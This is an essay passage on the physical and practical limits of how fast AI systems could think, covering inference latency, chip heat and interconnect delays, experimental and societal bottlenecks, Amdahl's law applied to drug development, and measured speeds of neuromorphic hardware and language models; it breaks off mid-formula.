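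A single line of text can't fill a batch by itself, because the model needs each token before it can choose the next, as *LLM inference speed of light* (2024) explains. Speculative decoding partly gets around this. A small, fast model guesses several tokens ahead, and the large model checks all the guesses in one forward pass and keeps those before the first one it rejects. If the small model guesses five tokens and each has an 80% chance of acceptance, a pass yields 3.4 tokens on average. Erdil estimates that the method can roughly double the speed, after allowing for the small model's running time.

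### Splitting one thought across many chips

A single H100 needs 21 milliseconds to read the weights, but 26 chips sharing them could do it in less than one millisecond. Before Erdil wrote his essay, Steinhardt (2022) had worked out how far this could go in *How fast can we perform a forward pass*. He divides each matrix multiplication into blocks and gives each block to a different A100, using 512 to 2,048 chips in total. Each multiplication then takes 4 to 5 microseconds, so a model with 160 sequential multiplications completes a forward pass in about 0.7 milliseconds. That is nearly 30 times faster than Erdil's 20 milliseconds.

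Steinhardt also calculates the cost of further speed. Running each chip at a third of its full efficiency triples the cost of each token but generates tokens nine times faster. In general, cutting efficiency by a factor of k raises speed by a factor of k², until delays in sending data between chips become important. A service may therefore be slow only because its customers won't pay for more speed.

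Erdil's 2025 paper asks why, if the exchange is so favourable, companies don't offer much faster models. He concludes that the delays between chips become important very early. When several chips share a multiplication, they have to add their partial results together before the next one can start. This happens about four times per layer, and it takes longer when more chips take part. With one microsecond for each hop between neighbouring chips, his simplest formula for N chips is:

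time per token = layers × 4 × 2 µs × (√N − 1) + bytes of weights ÷ (N × memory bandwidth)

The second term falls as the number of chips grows, but the first term rises. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers and takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes a weight. On H100s, the formula gives these speeds:

| Chips | Delay between chips | Reading weights | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.2 ms | 5.3 ms | 155 |
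| 26 | 2.6 ms | 1.6 ms | 235 |
| 100 | 5.8 ms | 0.4 ms | 160 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 ms | 0.04 ms | 50 |

The model runs fastest on 26 chips, and adding more slows it down, however much the operator is willing to spend. (The last row is too pessimistic, because an engineer would connect that many chips in a pattern that needs fewer hops.) At the best number of chips, doubling the memory bandwidth shortens the time per token by only about 20%.

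This is a stronger claim than the one in Erdil's essay, where the 100 microseconds came from wanting to use each chip efficiently. An operator with enough money could use chips inefficiently, but money alone doesn't remove the delay between today's GPUs. Still, that delay comes from the design of the equipment and has little to do with the speed of light. A signal in optical fibre travels 200 metres in one microsecond, and chips in the same server are less than a metre apart.

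### Why clock speeds stalled

A faster clock would shorten every step of the calculation, but chip makers largely gave up on this in the mid-2000s because of heat. Whenever a transistor switches, it charges or drains a tiny store of electricity, and the energy ends up as heat. The power that a chip uses for switching is

P = a × C × V² × f

where C is the capacitance (the amount of charge the circuits store per volt), V is the voltage, f is the clock speed, and a is the fraction of the circuits that switch in a given cycle.

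For about thirty years, smaller transistors allowed faster clocks without extra heat. In 1974, the IBM engineer Robert Dennard and his colleagues explained why. If each new generation of transistors is 1.4 times smaller in length and width, the capacitance and voltage of each transistor fall by a factor of 1.4, and the clock can run 1.4 times faster. Each transistor then uses half as much power, but twice as many fit into each square centimetre, so the heat per square centimetre stays the same.

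The voltage couldn't keep falling, because at very low voltages transistors leak current even when they are off. With the voltage fixed, a smaller and faster transistor uses as much power as the old one, so the heat per square centimetre doubles with each generation. Intel's Pentium 4 reached 3.8 GHz in 2004, and twenty years later the fastest desktop processors ran at only about 6 GHz. Manufacturers used the extra transistors to do more work in parallel. Running an existing chip faster also takes much more power, since a faster clock usually needs a higher voltage. Raising both by 20% multiplies the power by 1.2³, an increase of 73%.

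One critic cited heat as evidence against Erdil's view. A high-end processor gives off about 100 watts per square centimetre. If the chip is a millimetre thick, that is 1,000 watts per cubic centimetre, against about 0.01 in the brain. The critic argued that engineers have already pushed silicon close to its limits, while the brain runs far below them, so a chip that could do the brain's computation at all could do it much faster by using more power.

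The argument is sound as far as it goes, but the machines would need a lot of power. By Erdil's figures, an H100 uses 35 times as much energy per operation as the brain. Doing the brain's arithmetic 1,000 times faster would take about 1,000 H100s and 700 kilowatts. Doing it a million times faster would take about a million chips and 700 megawatts, as much as a large power station produces. Physics doesn't rule out using that much power, but whether so many chips could work on a single line of thought depends on the delays between them.

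### A circuit for every connection

In the most ambitious reply to Erdil, an engineer who works on AI chips described a machine that doesn't use GPUs. The engineer pointed out in the discussion that the brain has separate hardware for every connection, while a GPU uses the same arithmetic units for one layer after another. The machine would copy the brain by giving each of a model's 175 billion weights its own multiplier. An H100 has about 564,000 multipliers by the engineer's count, so the machine would need 310,000 times as much silicon as an H100. (The count seems to rely on the chip's speed with 8-bit numbers. For the 16-bit numbers that the engineer specified, the ratio would be about 600,000.) The engineer expected the machine to run one to two million times faster than the brain.

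That speedup assumes that a layer takes a single clock cycle. In a later comment, the engineer allowed about ten cycles per layer and 187 layers between seeing something and responding to it, which makes 1,870 cycles. At the H100's clock speed of 1.755 GHz, the response would take just over a microsecond. A person takes 300 milliseconds, so the machine would be about 280,000 times faster. A speedup of a million would need a clock of about 6 GHz. The engineer didn't expect anyone to build such a machine, because the same silicon earns more money when slower systems share it. The proposal is therefore about what is possible, and the engineer agreed with Erdil about the economics.

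More detailed designs need many more cycles. In *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) worked out how to build a model with 120 billion weights permanently into silicon. With the obvious method, the photomasks alone (the templates from which a factory prints circuits) would cost at least 6 billion dollars. They cut the estimated cost of preparing the whole design for production to 184 million dollars by encoding the weights in the pattern of metal wires above the transistors. They haven't built the machine, but in simulation it produces 249,960 tokens a second.

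That figure is the total throughput for up to 216 lines of text, which the machine handles at once. If all were in use, each would advance at about 1,160 tokens a second. At the machine's clock speed of 1 GHz, a token would then take about 860,000 cycles, or 24,000 per layer, whereas the engineer in the discussion had allowed ten cycles per layer. Dedicated circuits remove the wait for weights but not the other delays. For example, the design spreads the model over 16 chips, which have to exchange partial results several times in every layer.

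A smaller model can avoid some of those delays. In 2026 the company Taalas announced a chip with the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 8B built into it, and claimed 17,000 tokens a second for a single user. If each pass yields one token, each of the model's 32 layers takes less than 2 microseconds, under half the time an A100 needs for the smallest matrix multiplication. To reach this speed, Taalas had to store the weights in very few bits. Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1*, by a contractor for the company, acknowledges that this clearly made the model worse.

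*LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* lists further ways to save time, including models with fewer layers, liquid cooling that permits higher clock speeds, and chips that compute with light. It starts from a system made by the chip company Cerebras, which runs a 70-billion-weight model at 1,500 tokens a second and writes a program in 1.5 seconds. The essay suggests that all the improvements together might cut the 1.5 seconds to about 10 milliseconds. This is an informed guess, and some of the changes might reduce quality. But it doesn't conflict with Erdil's calculation, which was for the GPUs and models of early 2024.

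### Distance

Dedicated circuits take up space, and signals need time to cross it. Another participant applied the engineer's proposal to a machine with 10¹⁵ multipliers, closer to the number of connections in a brain. That machine would need as much silicon as nearly two billion H100s, which would cover about two square kilometres if laid flat. Light can cross a kilometre 300,000 times a second, so if every part of the machine had to keep to the same clock, that clock could run no faster than 300 kHz. This is only 300 times the 1 kHz the engineer had assumed for the brain.

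The engineer replied that a large machine doesn't need a single clock. It could consist of thousands of chips, each with its own clock. Each group of chips could handle one layer and pass its results along optical links. The other participant answered that a token would still have to wait for the signals to arrive.

A rough calculation suggests that both were partly right. Suppose the machine has 200 layers, each on a patch of silicon about 95 metres across. Any output of a layer can depend on any of its inputs, so signals have to cross the patch before the next layer can start. At the speed of light, this takes about 0.3 microseconds per layer, or about 63 microseconds for all 200. A person takes 300 milliseconds, so the machine could be nearly 5,000 times faster, which is far more than 300 times but well short of a million.

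To go faster, the designer would have to bring the parts closer together. If each chip is a millimetre thick, stacking them all would give a cube only 12 metres wide, which light crosses in 40 nanoseconds. But the cube would be extremely hard to cool. Two billion H100s at full power would use more than a trillion watts, about a third of the world's average electricity supply. Even if only one of the 200 layers worked at a time, the cube would give off about 6 billion watts, the output of several large power stations. Using less energy per operation would make cooling easier. The brain uses far less than an H100, so this is physically possible, but nobody has yet built a machine that combines the brain's efficiency with the speed of a chip.

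## The case that the outside world sets the pace

Even a machine that thought a million times faster than a person would often have to wait. Cells in a dish need days to grow, clinical trials run for years, and a committee may meet only once a month. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, used such delays to argue against sudden technological leaps in *Thinkism* (2008), a post on his blog The Technium. "Thinkism" is his name for the belief that anyone who thinks about a problem cleverly enough can solve it.

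### Thinking and experiments

Kelly was answering people who expected a singularity, a burst of progress that would begin once machines could improve themselves. In one version, a smarter-than-human AI takes over the internet's spare computing power within hours and learns to design proteins within a few more. It then orders samples from a dozen laboratories, and two days later the proteins assemble themselves into a device that can build more nanotechnology.

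Kelly objected that this confuses intelligence with work. Nobody could find out how the human body works just by reading every existing paper, because the papers don't contain enough data. The missing data have to come from experiments, which take days, months or years on living things. He also argued that without a particle collider, physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles. A computer can run a simulated cell faster than a real one, but researchers still have to check the simulation against real cells, which grow and react at their usual speed.

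Kelly's conclusion is narrower than his tone suggests. He thinks machines will probably become smarter than people and has no doubt that they could speed up science, but he denies that great discoveries would follow in the first hour, day or year. He expects an achievement such as immortality to need many generations of experiments on living organisms.

Part of the scenario Kelly mocked has since nearly happened. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, can predict the folded shape of many proteins in minutes, while laboratory work can take months or years. But its developers trained it on more than 100,000 structures that laboratories had measured over about half a century. AlphaFold supports Kelly's view that knowledge starts with experiments, but it also shows how much a better method can extract from existing data.

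*Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly, argues that people often miss ideas they could have worked out. Ancient civilizations had the materials for a hot-air balloon, but the first recorded flight was in 1783. An Assyrian lens survives from about 2,700 years ago, yet nobody built a microscope until around 1600. But such examples are easy to choose in hindsight, and the ancients may have lacked good glass, cheap cloth or a reason to fly, rather than the idea.

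### Waiting for people

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by Knight Columbia, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor extend the argument from laboratories to companies, hospitals and governments. They distinguish between the invention of AI methods, the development of useful products, and the slow spread of those products through society. Each stage has its own speed limits, and they expect the largest economic effects to take decades.

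People who think the outside world sets the pace cite electricity as their main precedent. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electric power hardly showed up in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little until they rearranged their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and organized workers. They could learn how to do this only by trying it, industry by industry.

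Narayanan and Kapoor also compare AlphaZero with self-driving cars. AlphaZero became better than any human at chess within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice and correction, but this took more than two decades because developers couldn't safely put large numbers of unproven cars on the road. Narayanan and Kapoor see "hard limits" on gaining knowledge that requires experiments on people, from drug tests to economic policy, because societies probably won't, and shouldn't, allow such experiments to multiply quickly.

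Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that speed itself matters much. They agree that human slowness helps explain why machines win at chess, but say that most work needs neither fast reactions nor long sequential calculations. When a task does need them, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers automate the fast part and people keep control of the whole. This argument is less convincing than their account of adoption. Writing a large program needs no fast reactions, but a programmer who thinks a hundred times faster will still finish it sooner. Their argument about adoption doesn't depend on whether speed matters in this way. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they maintain that it would hold even if AI systems began to improve themselves.

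AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that the boldest users set the pace of adoption, not the most careful. Hospitals still lack a good AI tool for predicting sepsis, but the paper cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT when making clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their institutions. Self-driving cars took decades to develop, while a teenager can learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice. The paper attributes this gap to how inefficiently current AI learns from data, and argues that future AI may learn more efficiently.

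But developers also have to show that a car is safe, however quickly it learns. Traffic in the United States causes roughly one death per 100 million miles. If a new kind of car were exactly that dangerous, its chance of covering n hundred million miles without a death would be e⁻ⁿ, which falls to 5% at n = 3. A fleet would therefore need to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it is no more dangerous than human drivers. Ten thousand cars driving 300 miles a day could do this in 100 days. The wait can be that short only if the public accepts 10,000 unproven cars on the road, which is the social cost that Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind.

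### Five limits and a tenfold gain

Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, accepts many of these limits and still expects an enormous acceleration. Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He lists five things that could hold it back:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells, animals, machinery and people take time to respond, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
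- **Missing data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- **Complexity.** Chaotic systems defeat prediction. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, a measurement a thousand times more precise extends the forecast by only ten days.
- **Human constraints.** Laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials slow many changes, and an AI with good values wouldn't break them.
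- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, for example, and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy.

Amodei expects these limits to matter most at first. Over time, the AI would find ways around some of them, perhaps by replacing experiments on animals with experiments on cells. He guesses that it would make major discoveries in biology at least ten times faster, fitting 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10. He is open to 1,000 years of progress in that time, but "very skeptical" of 100 years of progress in one year.

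The last two judgements are compatible, even though both imply at least a hundredfold acceleration, because one concerns throughput and the other latency. Many research projects can run side by side, but a cure that needs five successive rounds of year-long experiments still takes five years.

Amodei uses the history of biology to argue that better thinkers would help. A small number of researchers made many of the major discoveries, often several each, which suggests that skill mattered more than luck or long experiments. He also points to CRISPR, a gene-editing method based on part of the bacterial immune system. Biologists had known about that part since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to see that it could be used to edit genes in general. They spent some of those years on experiments to find out what it did in bacteria, so a faster thinker could have removed only part of the delay.

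A participant in a LessWrong discussion, *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, doubts that anyone can be confident that most of the bottlenecks on Amodei's list can't be sped up or avoided. Amodei mostly agrees, since he treats only physical laws as absolute. They disagree about how long it would take to find ways around the other bottlenecks.

### Amdahl's law

A simple formula gives the most that faster thinking can achieve if nothing else changes. Suppose a job takes one unit of time, and a machine does a share p of it s times faster. The remaining share, 1 − p, takes as long as before, and the faster part now takes p/s. The whole job therefore runs faster by a factor of

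1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

This is Amdahl's law. The computer designer Gene Amdahl made the argument in 1967 about the limits of parallel computers, but it applies to any process. If thinking takes up 90% of a job, so that p = 0.9, then thinking 10 times faster finishes the job 5.3 times sooner. Thinking 1,000 times faster finishes it only 9.9 times sooner, and even instant thought would finish it only 10 times sooner.

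By this formula, faster thinking alone could produce Amodei's tenfold gain only if everything else took at most a tenth of biologists' time. Biologists who wait months for results from animals presumably spend more than a tenth of their time waiting. His estimate therefore also relies on the AI choosing different experiments and running many at once.

Drug development shows how the law works in practice. In 2010 Steven Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly published typical figures for each stage.

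| Stage | What happens | Length | Candidates that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Chemists find and improve a promising molecule | 4.5 years | 51% |
| Preclinical tests | Researchers test it on cells and animals | 1 year | 69% |
| Phase 1 trial | A small group of people takes it, mainly to test its safety | 1.5 years | 54% |
| Phase 2 trial | Patients take it, to see whether it works | 2.5 years | 34% |
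| Phase 3 trial | A large trial confirms the benefit and looks for side effects | 2.5 years | 70% |
| Approval and launch | Regulators review the evidence | 1.5 years | 91% |

The stages add up to 13.5 years. Suppose, very generously, that discovery, preclinical tests and approval consist entirely of thinking. They take 7 years, so p is 0.52, and a mind 1,000 times faster than a human one would complete the whole process only 2.1 times as fast, because the 6.5 years of trials would remain. If half of the 7 years is instead spent waiting for experiments, even instant thought would cut the total only from 13.5 years to 10.

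### Shrinking the slow stages

Amdahl's law assumes that the slow part stays the same, and replies to Kelly mostly dispute that assumption. One hope is that simulations will replace experiments. A very good simulation of cells and animals could remove most of the waiting from the early stages and bring drug development close to the generous estimate above, but the trials would still take 6.5 years. To shorten the trials too, a simulation would have to predict patients' reactions so well that regulators trusted it. They would first have to compare it with real trials, which run at the usual speed, as Kelly said. But once a simulation had proved reliable for one class of drugs, researchers could use it for many others without waiting for a new comparison each time.

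Running many experiments at once helps most when failure is common. Based on the figures in the table, only about 12% of the drugs that enter phase 1 reach patients. A company that tested candidates one at a time would need between eight and nine attempts on average to get a drug approved. An average attempt lasts 3.5 years because most failures come early, so the company would wait about 30 years for a success. If it tested 20 candidates at once, it would have a 92% chance of at least one approved drug after 8 years. This assumes the candidates succeed or fail independently, but 20 drugs based on the same mistaken theory would probably all fail.

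Better choices could achieve the same result with fewer trials. *Think Twice* suggests that a higher intelligence might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one would need a thousand to discover. In the drug example, a mind that always picked a successful candidate would also cut the average wait from 30 years to 8, with one set of trials instead of 20. Neither method can reduce the wait below 8 years unless the trials become shorter.

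More effective drugs would shorten clinical trials. Amodei blames much of the slowness of trials on drugs that barely work. The number of patients needed to detect a benefit is inversely proportional to the square of its size, so a drug with twice the effect needs a quarter as many patients. Doctors can recruit a smaller group sooner, but they still have to wait for the benefit to appear in each patient.

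The COVID-19 vaccines show how much time people can save by redesigning the whole process. Researchers in China published the genome of the virus on 11 January 2020, and the American company Moderna and government scientists settled on a vaccine design two days later. The first volunteer received a dose 63 days after that. The phase 3 trial began another 133 days later, and Moderna applied for emergency authorization 126 days into the trial. The regulator granted it in 18 days. The whole process took 342 days, about one-fourteenth of the usual 13.5 years.

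People managed this by overlapping the stages, recruiting 30,000 volunteers for the last trial, and making doses before they knew whether the vaccine worked. They had already spent years studying related viruses and this type of vaccine. Infections were also so common that the trial produced an answer within months. A slower-spreading disease would have taken longer to study.

Faster thinking would have added little after the redesign. The vaccine's design and the regulator's review took 20 of the 342 days, so doing both instantly would have made the process only 6% faster. Volunteers in Moderna's trial received their two doses 28 days apart, and researchers counted infections from 14 days after the second dose. Those waits alone take 42 days, which would leave less than three weeks for everything else if regulators had approved such vaccines in about two months, as Amodei thinks they arguably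 should have.

Drugs against ageing would be harder to develop quickly, because their full effects take decades to appear. Instead of waiting for those effects, researchers could measure a biomarker, a sign in the body that changes early and predicts later health. Amodei suggests that reliable biomarkers of ageing may be what this research needs most. Proving a biomarker reliable could take a long time, although experiments on short-lived animals might provide early evidence.

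### Robots that build robots

In drug trials, people mostly wait for human bodies, but in industry they wait for construction and manufacturing, which machines could speed up directly. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder of Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) estimates how fast an economy could grow if robots built the factories, the mines and more robots. He assumes that AI can do all human cognitive work and control robots well enough to do the physical work too, though he says current systems aren't close to this. He doesn't assume any new technology or intelligence beyond the human level.

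Binder uses US government tables from 2017 that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. An aluminium smelter, for example, needs electricity, ore and machinery, and the suppliers of these need inputs of their own. Binder adds the robots and computer chips that would replace human workers, and uses John von Neumann's method to calculate the fastest rate at which such an economy can expand.

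| Case | Time for output to double |
|---|---|
| The automated economy reinvests everything | About 1 year |
| The same, with time for construction | Well under 2 years |
| It reinvests half of its output | 20 months |
| It burns no fossil fuels | Closer to 2 years than 1 |
| Electricity generation, starting from today's economy | About 4 years, then another 2 |

*The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, Hanson's summary of economic history on Overcoming Bias, puts the modern economy's doubling time at about fifteen years. According to Binder, it can't grow much faster because new factories need workers. People therefore consume about four-fifths of what they produce and use most of the rest to replace worn-out equipment. Robots would remove that limit. A $30,000 robot that did the work of someone paid $30 an hour would pay for itself after 1,000 hours, or six weeks around the clock.

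The growth would start slowly because suitable robots and the tools for making them are scarce today. Binder expects the economy's total output to take several years to double for the first time. After that, even annual doubling would multiply output by about 1,000 in ten years.

Forethought, a group that studies the effects of advanced AI, argues in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that the doublings could become shorter. Twice as many robots can build twice as many things, as long as resources last. If the robots also improve their own technology, each doubling takes less time than the one before. For example, if the first took a year and each later one took 20% less time than the last, even an endless series of doublings would fit into five years, so growth would have to hit a physical limit before then.

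In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss the case for an economy that doubles every week. They describe three phases, in which AI first directs human workers, then robots reproduce without human help, and finally machines build products with atomic precision. Nobody has built a general-purpose factory that works with atomic precision, so the case for weekly doubling is much more speculative than Binder's estimate. Bacteria can double in 20 minutes, which proves that fast reproduction is physically possible, but they grow in a broth that already contains their nutrients, while robots would have to mine and refine their materials.

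Natural resources don't seem to rule out Binder's slower growth. Mining makes up only about 1% of output in his model, so it could become much more expensive without slowing the economy much. He expects cheap oil to run out after output has grown severalfold, but solar and nuclear power could replace it.

Another objection is that robots may be unable to do some essential jobs. Binder answers that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers, because workers freed from the other tasks could move to the ones that remained. This is Amdahl's law again, with 5% of the work left to people and a limit of 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20. But the shortage would begin much sooner if the remaining tasks needed a rare skill that the freed workers lacked.

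Binder disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor most about how soon this could start. He says slow adoption would delay the growth by a few years but not prevent it, since AI workers would fit into existing businesses much as skilled new employees do. He also doubts that regulation could stop it, because some country would allow the robots and grow rich. But his tables describe industries whose methods already work. They don't show how long companies would need to learn to run a mine or a chip factory without people. That kind of learning took decades when factories switched to electricity.

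## How fast artificial neurons and language models run

Most of the speedups in the arguments so far, from 10,000 to a million times, were calculated for machines that nobody has built, but we can measure the speed of two kinds that exist. Engineers have made artificial neurons that fire far faster than living ones, although mostly in tiny networks. Language models do many tasks that people do by thinking, and some now write hundreds or thousands of tokens a second.

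### Analogue neurons and simulated cortex

A neuromorphic chip contains circuits that imitate neurons and send each other spikes. On BrainScaleS-2, a chip from Heidelberg University, these circuits are analogue. A voltage in each one rises and falls as a neuron's membrane voltage does, so no program calculates it. Because the circuits charge and discharge much faster than a cell, the network runs about 1,000 times faster than a biological one.

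Each BrainScaleS-2 chip has 512 neurons and about 131,000 synapses. A digital computer can simulate a large network with few circuits by updating the neurons in turn, but an analogue neuron runs continuously, so its circuit can't be shared and a larger network needs more chips. *The BrainScaleS-2 multi-chip system* (Ilmberger and Schemmel, 2025) describes a machine that will hold 24 chips, with 12,000 neurons and 3 million synapses. So far, spikes have been timed only on a four-chip prototype, where they took 0.9 to 1.3 microseconds to travel from one chip to another. In a network running 1,000 times faster than biology, that delay corresponds to about one millisecond of biological time, roughly a tenth of the time over which a neuron adds up its inputs. At a million times biological speed, the same delay would correspond to about a second, far too long for the network to behave like a brain.

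The support electronics of the 24-chip machine need about 400 watts, while a human brain runs on about 20. Much of the 400 watts comes from reusing older parts, which draw over ten times as much power as the neuron chips. Even with better parts, a brain-sized version would be enormous, since Bostrom's figures of 10¹¹ neurons with 5,000 synapses each imply 200 million chips for the neurons and nearly 4 billion for the synapses.

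Digital hardware has run a much larger network faster than real time. *Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) reviews attempts to speed up a model of all the neurons and synapses beneath one square millimetre of cortex. The model has on the order of 100,000 neurons and a billion synapses. When it appeared in 2014, a computer needed several minutes to simulate one second of activity. A simulation first matched real time in 2019, and in 2023 a cluster of 35 reprogrammable chips ran the model 20 times faster than real time.

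Going faster is difficult because the simulation has to update every neuron at least once per 0.1 milliseconds of simulated time, and each update needs the spikes from the one before. At 100 times real time, the computers have one microsecond for each update. Delivering a message over a modern network link can take half of that. On a GPU, one of the leading programs launches four operations per update, and each launch takes at least 2.5 microseconds, so the launches alone limit the simulation to about 10 times real time. Senk and colleagues think specialised hardware could reach 100 times real time.

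The model reproduces the pattern of firing in real cortex, but it doesn't recognise or decide anything, so its speed doesn't yet show how fast a machine could think. Scaling it up would also take a lot of power. The 35-chip cluster uses 48 nanojoules for each synaptic event (one spike arriving at one synapse). The model produces about 960 million of these events per simulated second, so running it at 20 times real time takes about 920 watts. The human cortex covers roughly 200,000 square millimetres, so simulating all of it with one cluster per square millimetre would take about 180 megawatts, not counting the long-distance connections between clusters.

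A synaptic event in the brain uses between 19 and 760 femtojoules (a femtojoule is a millionth of a nanojoule). An earlier Heidelberg machine, which covers an entire silicon wafer with analogue neurons, runs 10,000 times faster than biological neurons but uses 12 nanojoules per synaptic event, 16,000 to 630,000 times as much as the brain. Only a reduced version of the cortex model fits on the wafer.

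### Neurons made from light and superconductors

Artificial neurons that work with light can fire much faster. *GHz spiking neuromorphic photonic chip with in-situ training* (Xiang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) reports on a silicon chip whose neurons can fire up to 4 billion times a second, 20 million times the 200 Hz usually given for biological neurons. Each neuron is a microscopic ring that guides light. Incoming light pulses produce a current that charges the ring, and once enough charge has built up, the ring emits its own pulse.

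The chip holds two networks of ten neurons each. In one test, four neurons learned to tell apart the letters S, J, T and U. In a harder test, the system reached 80% accuracy on KTH, a standard set of videos of people doing things like boxing and waving. A conventional computer turned the videos into spikes and adjusted the weights during training, so only part of the work ran at the chip's full speed.

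Another photonic system learns by trial and error. It has 16 channels and 272 adjustable values, according to Optica's *Photonic chips advance real time learning in spiking neural systems*. A signal passes through it in 320 picoseconds (trillionths of a second), according to *Nonlinear Photonic Neuromorphic Chips for Spiking Reinforcement Learning* (2025). The optical part does 1.39 trillion simple operations per joule, almost exactly as many as an H100 GPU by Erdil's figures, so using light makes the system very fast but no more energy-efficient than a GPU.

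In *Ultrafast neural sampling with spiking nanolasers*, Boikov, de Rossi and Petrovici (2025) predict that networks of tiny lasers that emit spikes on a scale of nanoseconds would improve on the speed and power of current neuromorphic systems by several orders of magnitude. Experimenters have made single lasers that spike in this way, but the networks exist only as mathematical models.

The fastest artificial neurons use superconductors, materials that carry current without resistance. *Programmable superconducting neuron with dual-timescale plasticity for ultra-efficient neuromorphic computing* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a circuit in which each incoming pulse adds to a current circulating in a small loop. A resistor drains this current within tens of picoseconds. If enough pulses arrive before it drains away, the circuit emits a pulse of its own. It emits up to 45 billion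 pulses a second, 225 million times 200 Hz, and each uses only femtojoules of energy.

However, all pulses in these circuits are the same size, so a strong connection has to turn each incoming spike into several pulses. In a simulation, the pulses were 23 picoseconds apart. At that spacing, a connection of the maximum strength, which sends 20 pulses for each spike, needs 460 picoseconds to do so and can carry only about 2 billion spikes a second.

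The core the group built has 4 neurons and 16 synapses. It correctly classified four-pixel images and flowers from the Iris dataset, a set of measurements of three species. The group also reports 97.5% accuracy on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, but that figure comes from evaluating a larger design, not the core.

A larger system of these circuits is projected to use 11 femtojoules per synaptic event, less than even the lowest figure for the brain. But the circuits work only within a few degrees of absolute zero, where a refrigerator typically uses several hundred watts to remove one watt of heat. If the projection leaves out refrigeration, the brain still uses less energy per synaptic event.

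A team at NIST, the US standards institute, combines superconducting circuits with light. By 2022 it had made superconducting synapses that respond to single particles of light, but it had not yet added the light sources needed for complete neurons.

| System | Speed | Neurons in the network tested | Neurons in a brain, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cortex model on 35 reprogrammable chips | 20 times biological | About 100,000 | 1 million |
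| BrainScaleS-2, four chips | 1,000 times biological | 2,048 | 50 million |
| Photonic chip with ring neurons | Up to 4 billion spikes a second | 10 | 10 billion |
| Superconducting core | Up to 45 billion pulses a second | 4 | 25 billion |

The fastest artificial neurons are in the smallest networks, partly because the technologies are young and partly because connections are hard to add. In the superconducting core, outside equipment sets the strength of every synapse with steady currents. That is manageable for 16 synapses, but a network the size of the cortex model has a billion. Feldman's group was already more worried about wiring than about the speed of switches in 1987.

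### Measured speeds of language models

Language models resemble brains much less than these chips do, but they are far larger and do useful work. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (August 2026) introduced a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that writes up to 750 tokens a second on Cerebras hardware. OpenAI says this is up to 14 times faster than the standard service, which implies a standard speed of about 54 tokens a second, close to the 50 that Erdil calculated for the GPUs of early 2024. So far only selected customers can use the fast version.

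Independent measurements exist for several other models. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI services, measured 981 tokens a second for Kimi K2.6, a model from Moonshot AI in Beijing that also runs on Cerebras hardware (VentureBeat, 2026). Nvidia reports that Artificial Analysis also measured 3,431 tokens a second for Gemma 4, a smaller model from Google, on Nvidia's Groq 3 LPX, a rack of chips designed for fast text generation. Nvidia also gives a higher figure of its own for coding questions. *Ultra-High Interactivity on NVIDIA GPUs* (Shan, Nishball and Quilici, 2026) reports 494 tokens a second on ordinary GPUs for GLM-5.1, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The programmer Simon Willison keeps a running record of such speeds on his blog, including the 17,000 tokens a second that Taalas claims for its chip (Willison, 2026).

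| Model | Weights | Hardware | Tokens a second for one user | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 744 billion | Eight Nvidia B200 GPUs | 494 | Shan and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast | Not published | Cerebras | Up to 750 | OpenAI |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 trillion, of which each token uses 32 billion | Cerebras | 981 | Artificial Analysis |
| Gemma 4 | 31 billion | Groq 3 LPX | 3,431 | Artificial Analysis |
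| Gemma 4, coding questions | 31 billion | Groq 3 LPX | 4,767 (median) | Nvidia |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | Taalas | 17,000 | Taalas |

The fastest model in the table, Llama 3.1 8B, is also the weakest. It dates from July 2024 and was small even then. In *LLMs can be faster*, Gwern values such demonstrations because they help people imagine an intelligence that is very fast rather than very smart.

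Large models have been catching up. In August 2024 Cerebras offered Llama 3.1 70B at 450 tokens a second, and two months later Willison saw it run at about 2,000. Cerebras has since moved to much larger models, such as Kimi K2.6, which has 14 times as many weights as that Llama model but uses fewer than half as many for each token.

### How the hardware reaches these speeds

Cerebras keeps a model's weights on the chip, which avoids the GPU's long waits for them. It makes each chip from a whole silicon wafer, about the size of a dinner plate, with 44 gigabytes of memory beside the arithmetic circuits. Kimi K2.6 takes up about 500 gigabytes at 4 bits a weight, so it needs at least 12 wafers, and Cerebras uses around 20. Each request passes through the model's layers from wafer to wafer while other people's requests occupy the rest of the machine, so it can serve many users without slowing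 any one of them much.

Steinhardt's formula helps to explain why faster memory matters so much. In *How fast can we perform a forward pass*, the time for one pass is proportional to

L × R³ ÷ C

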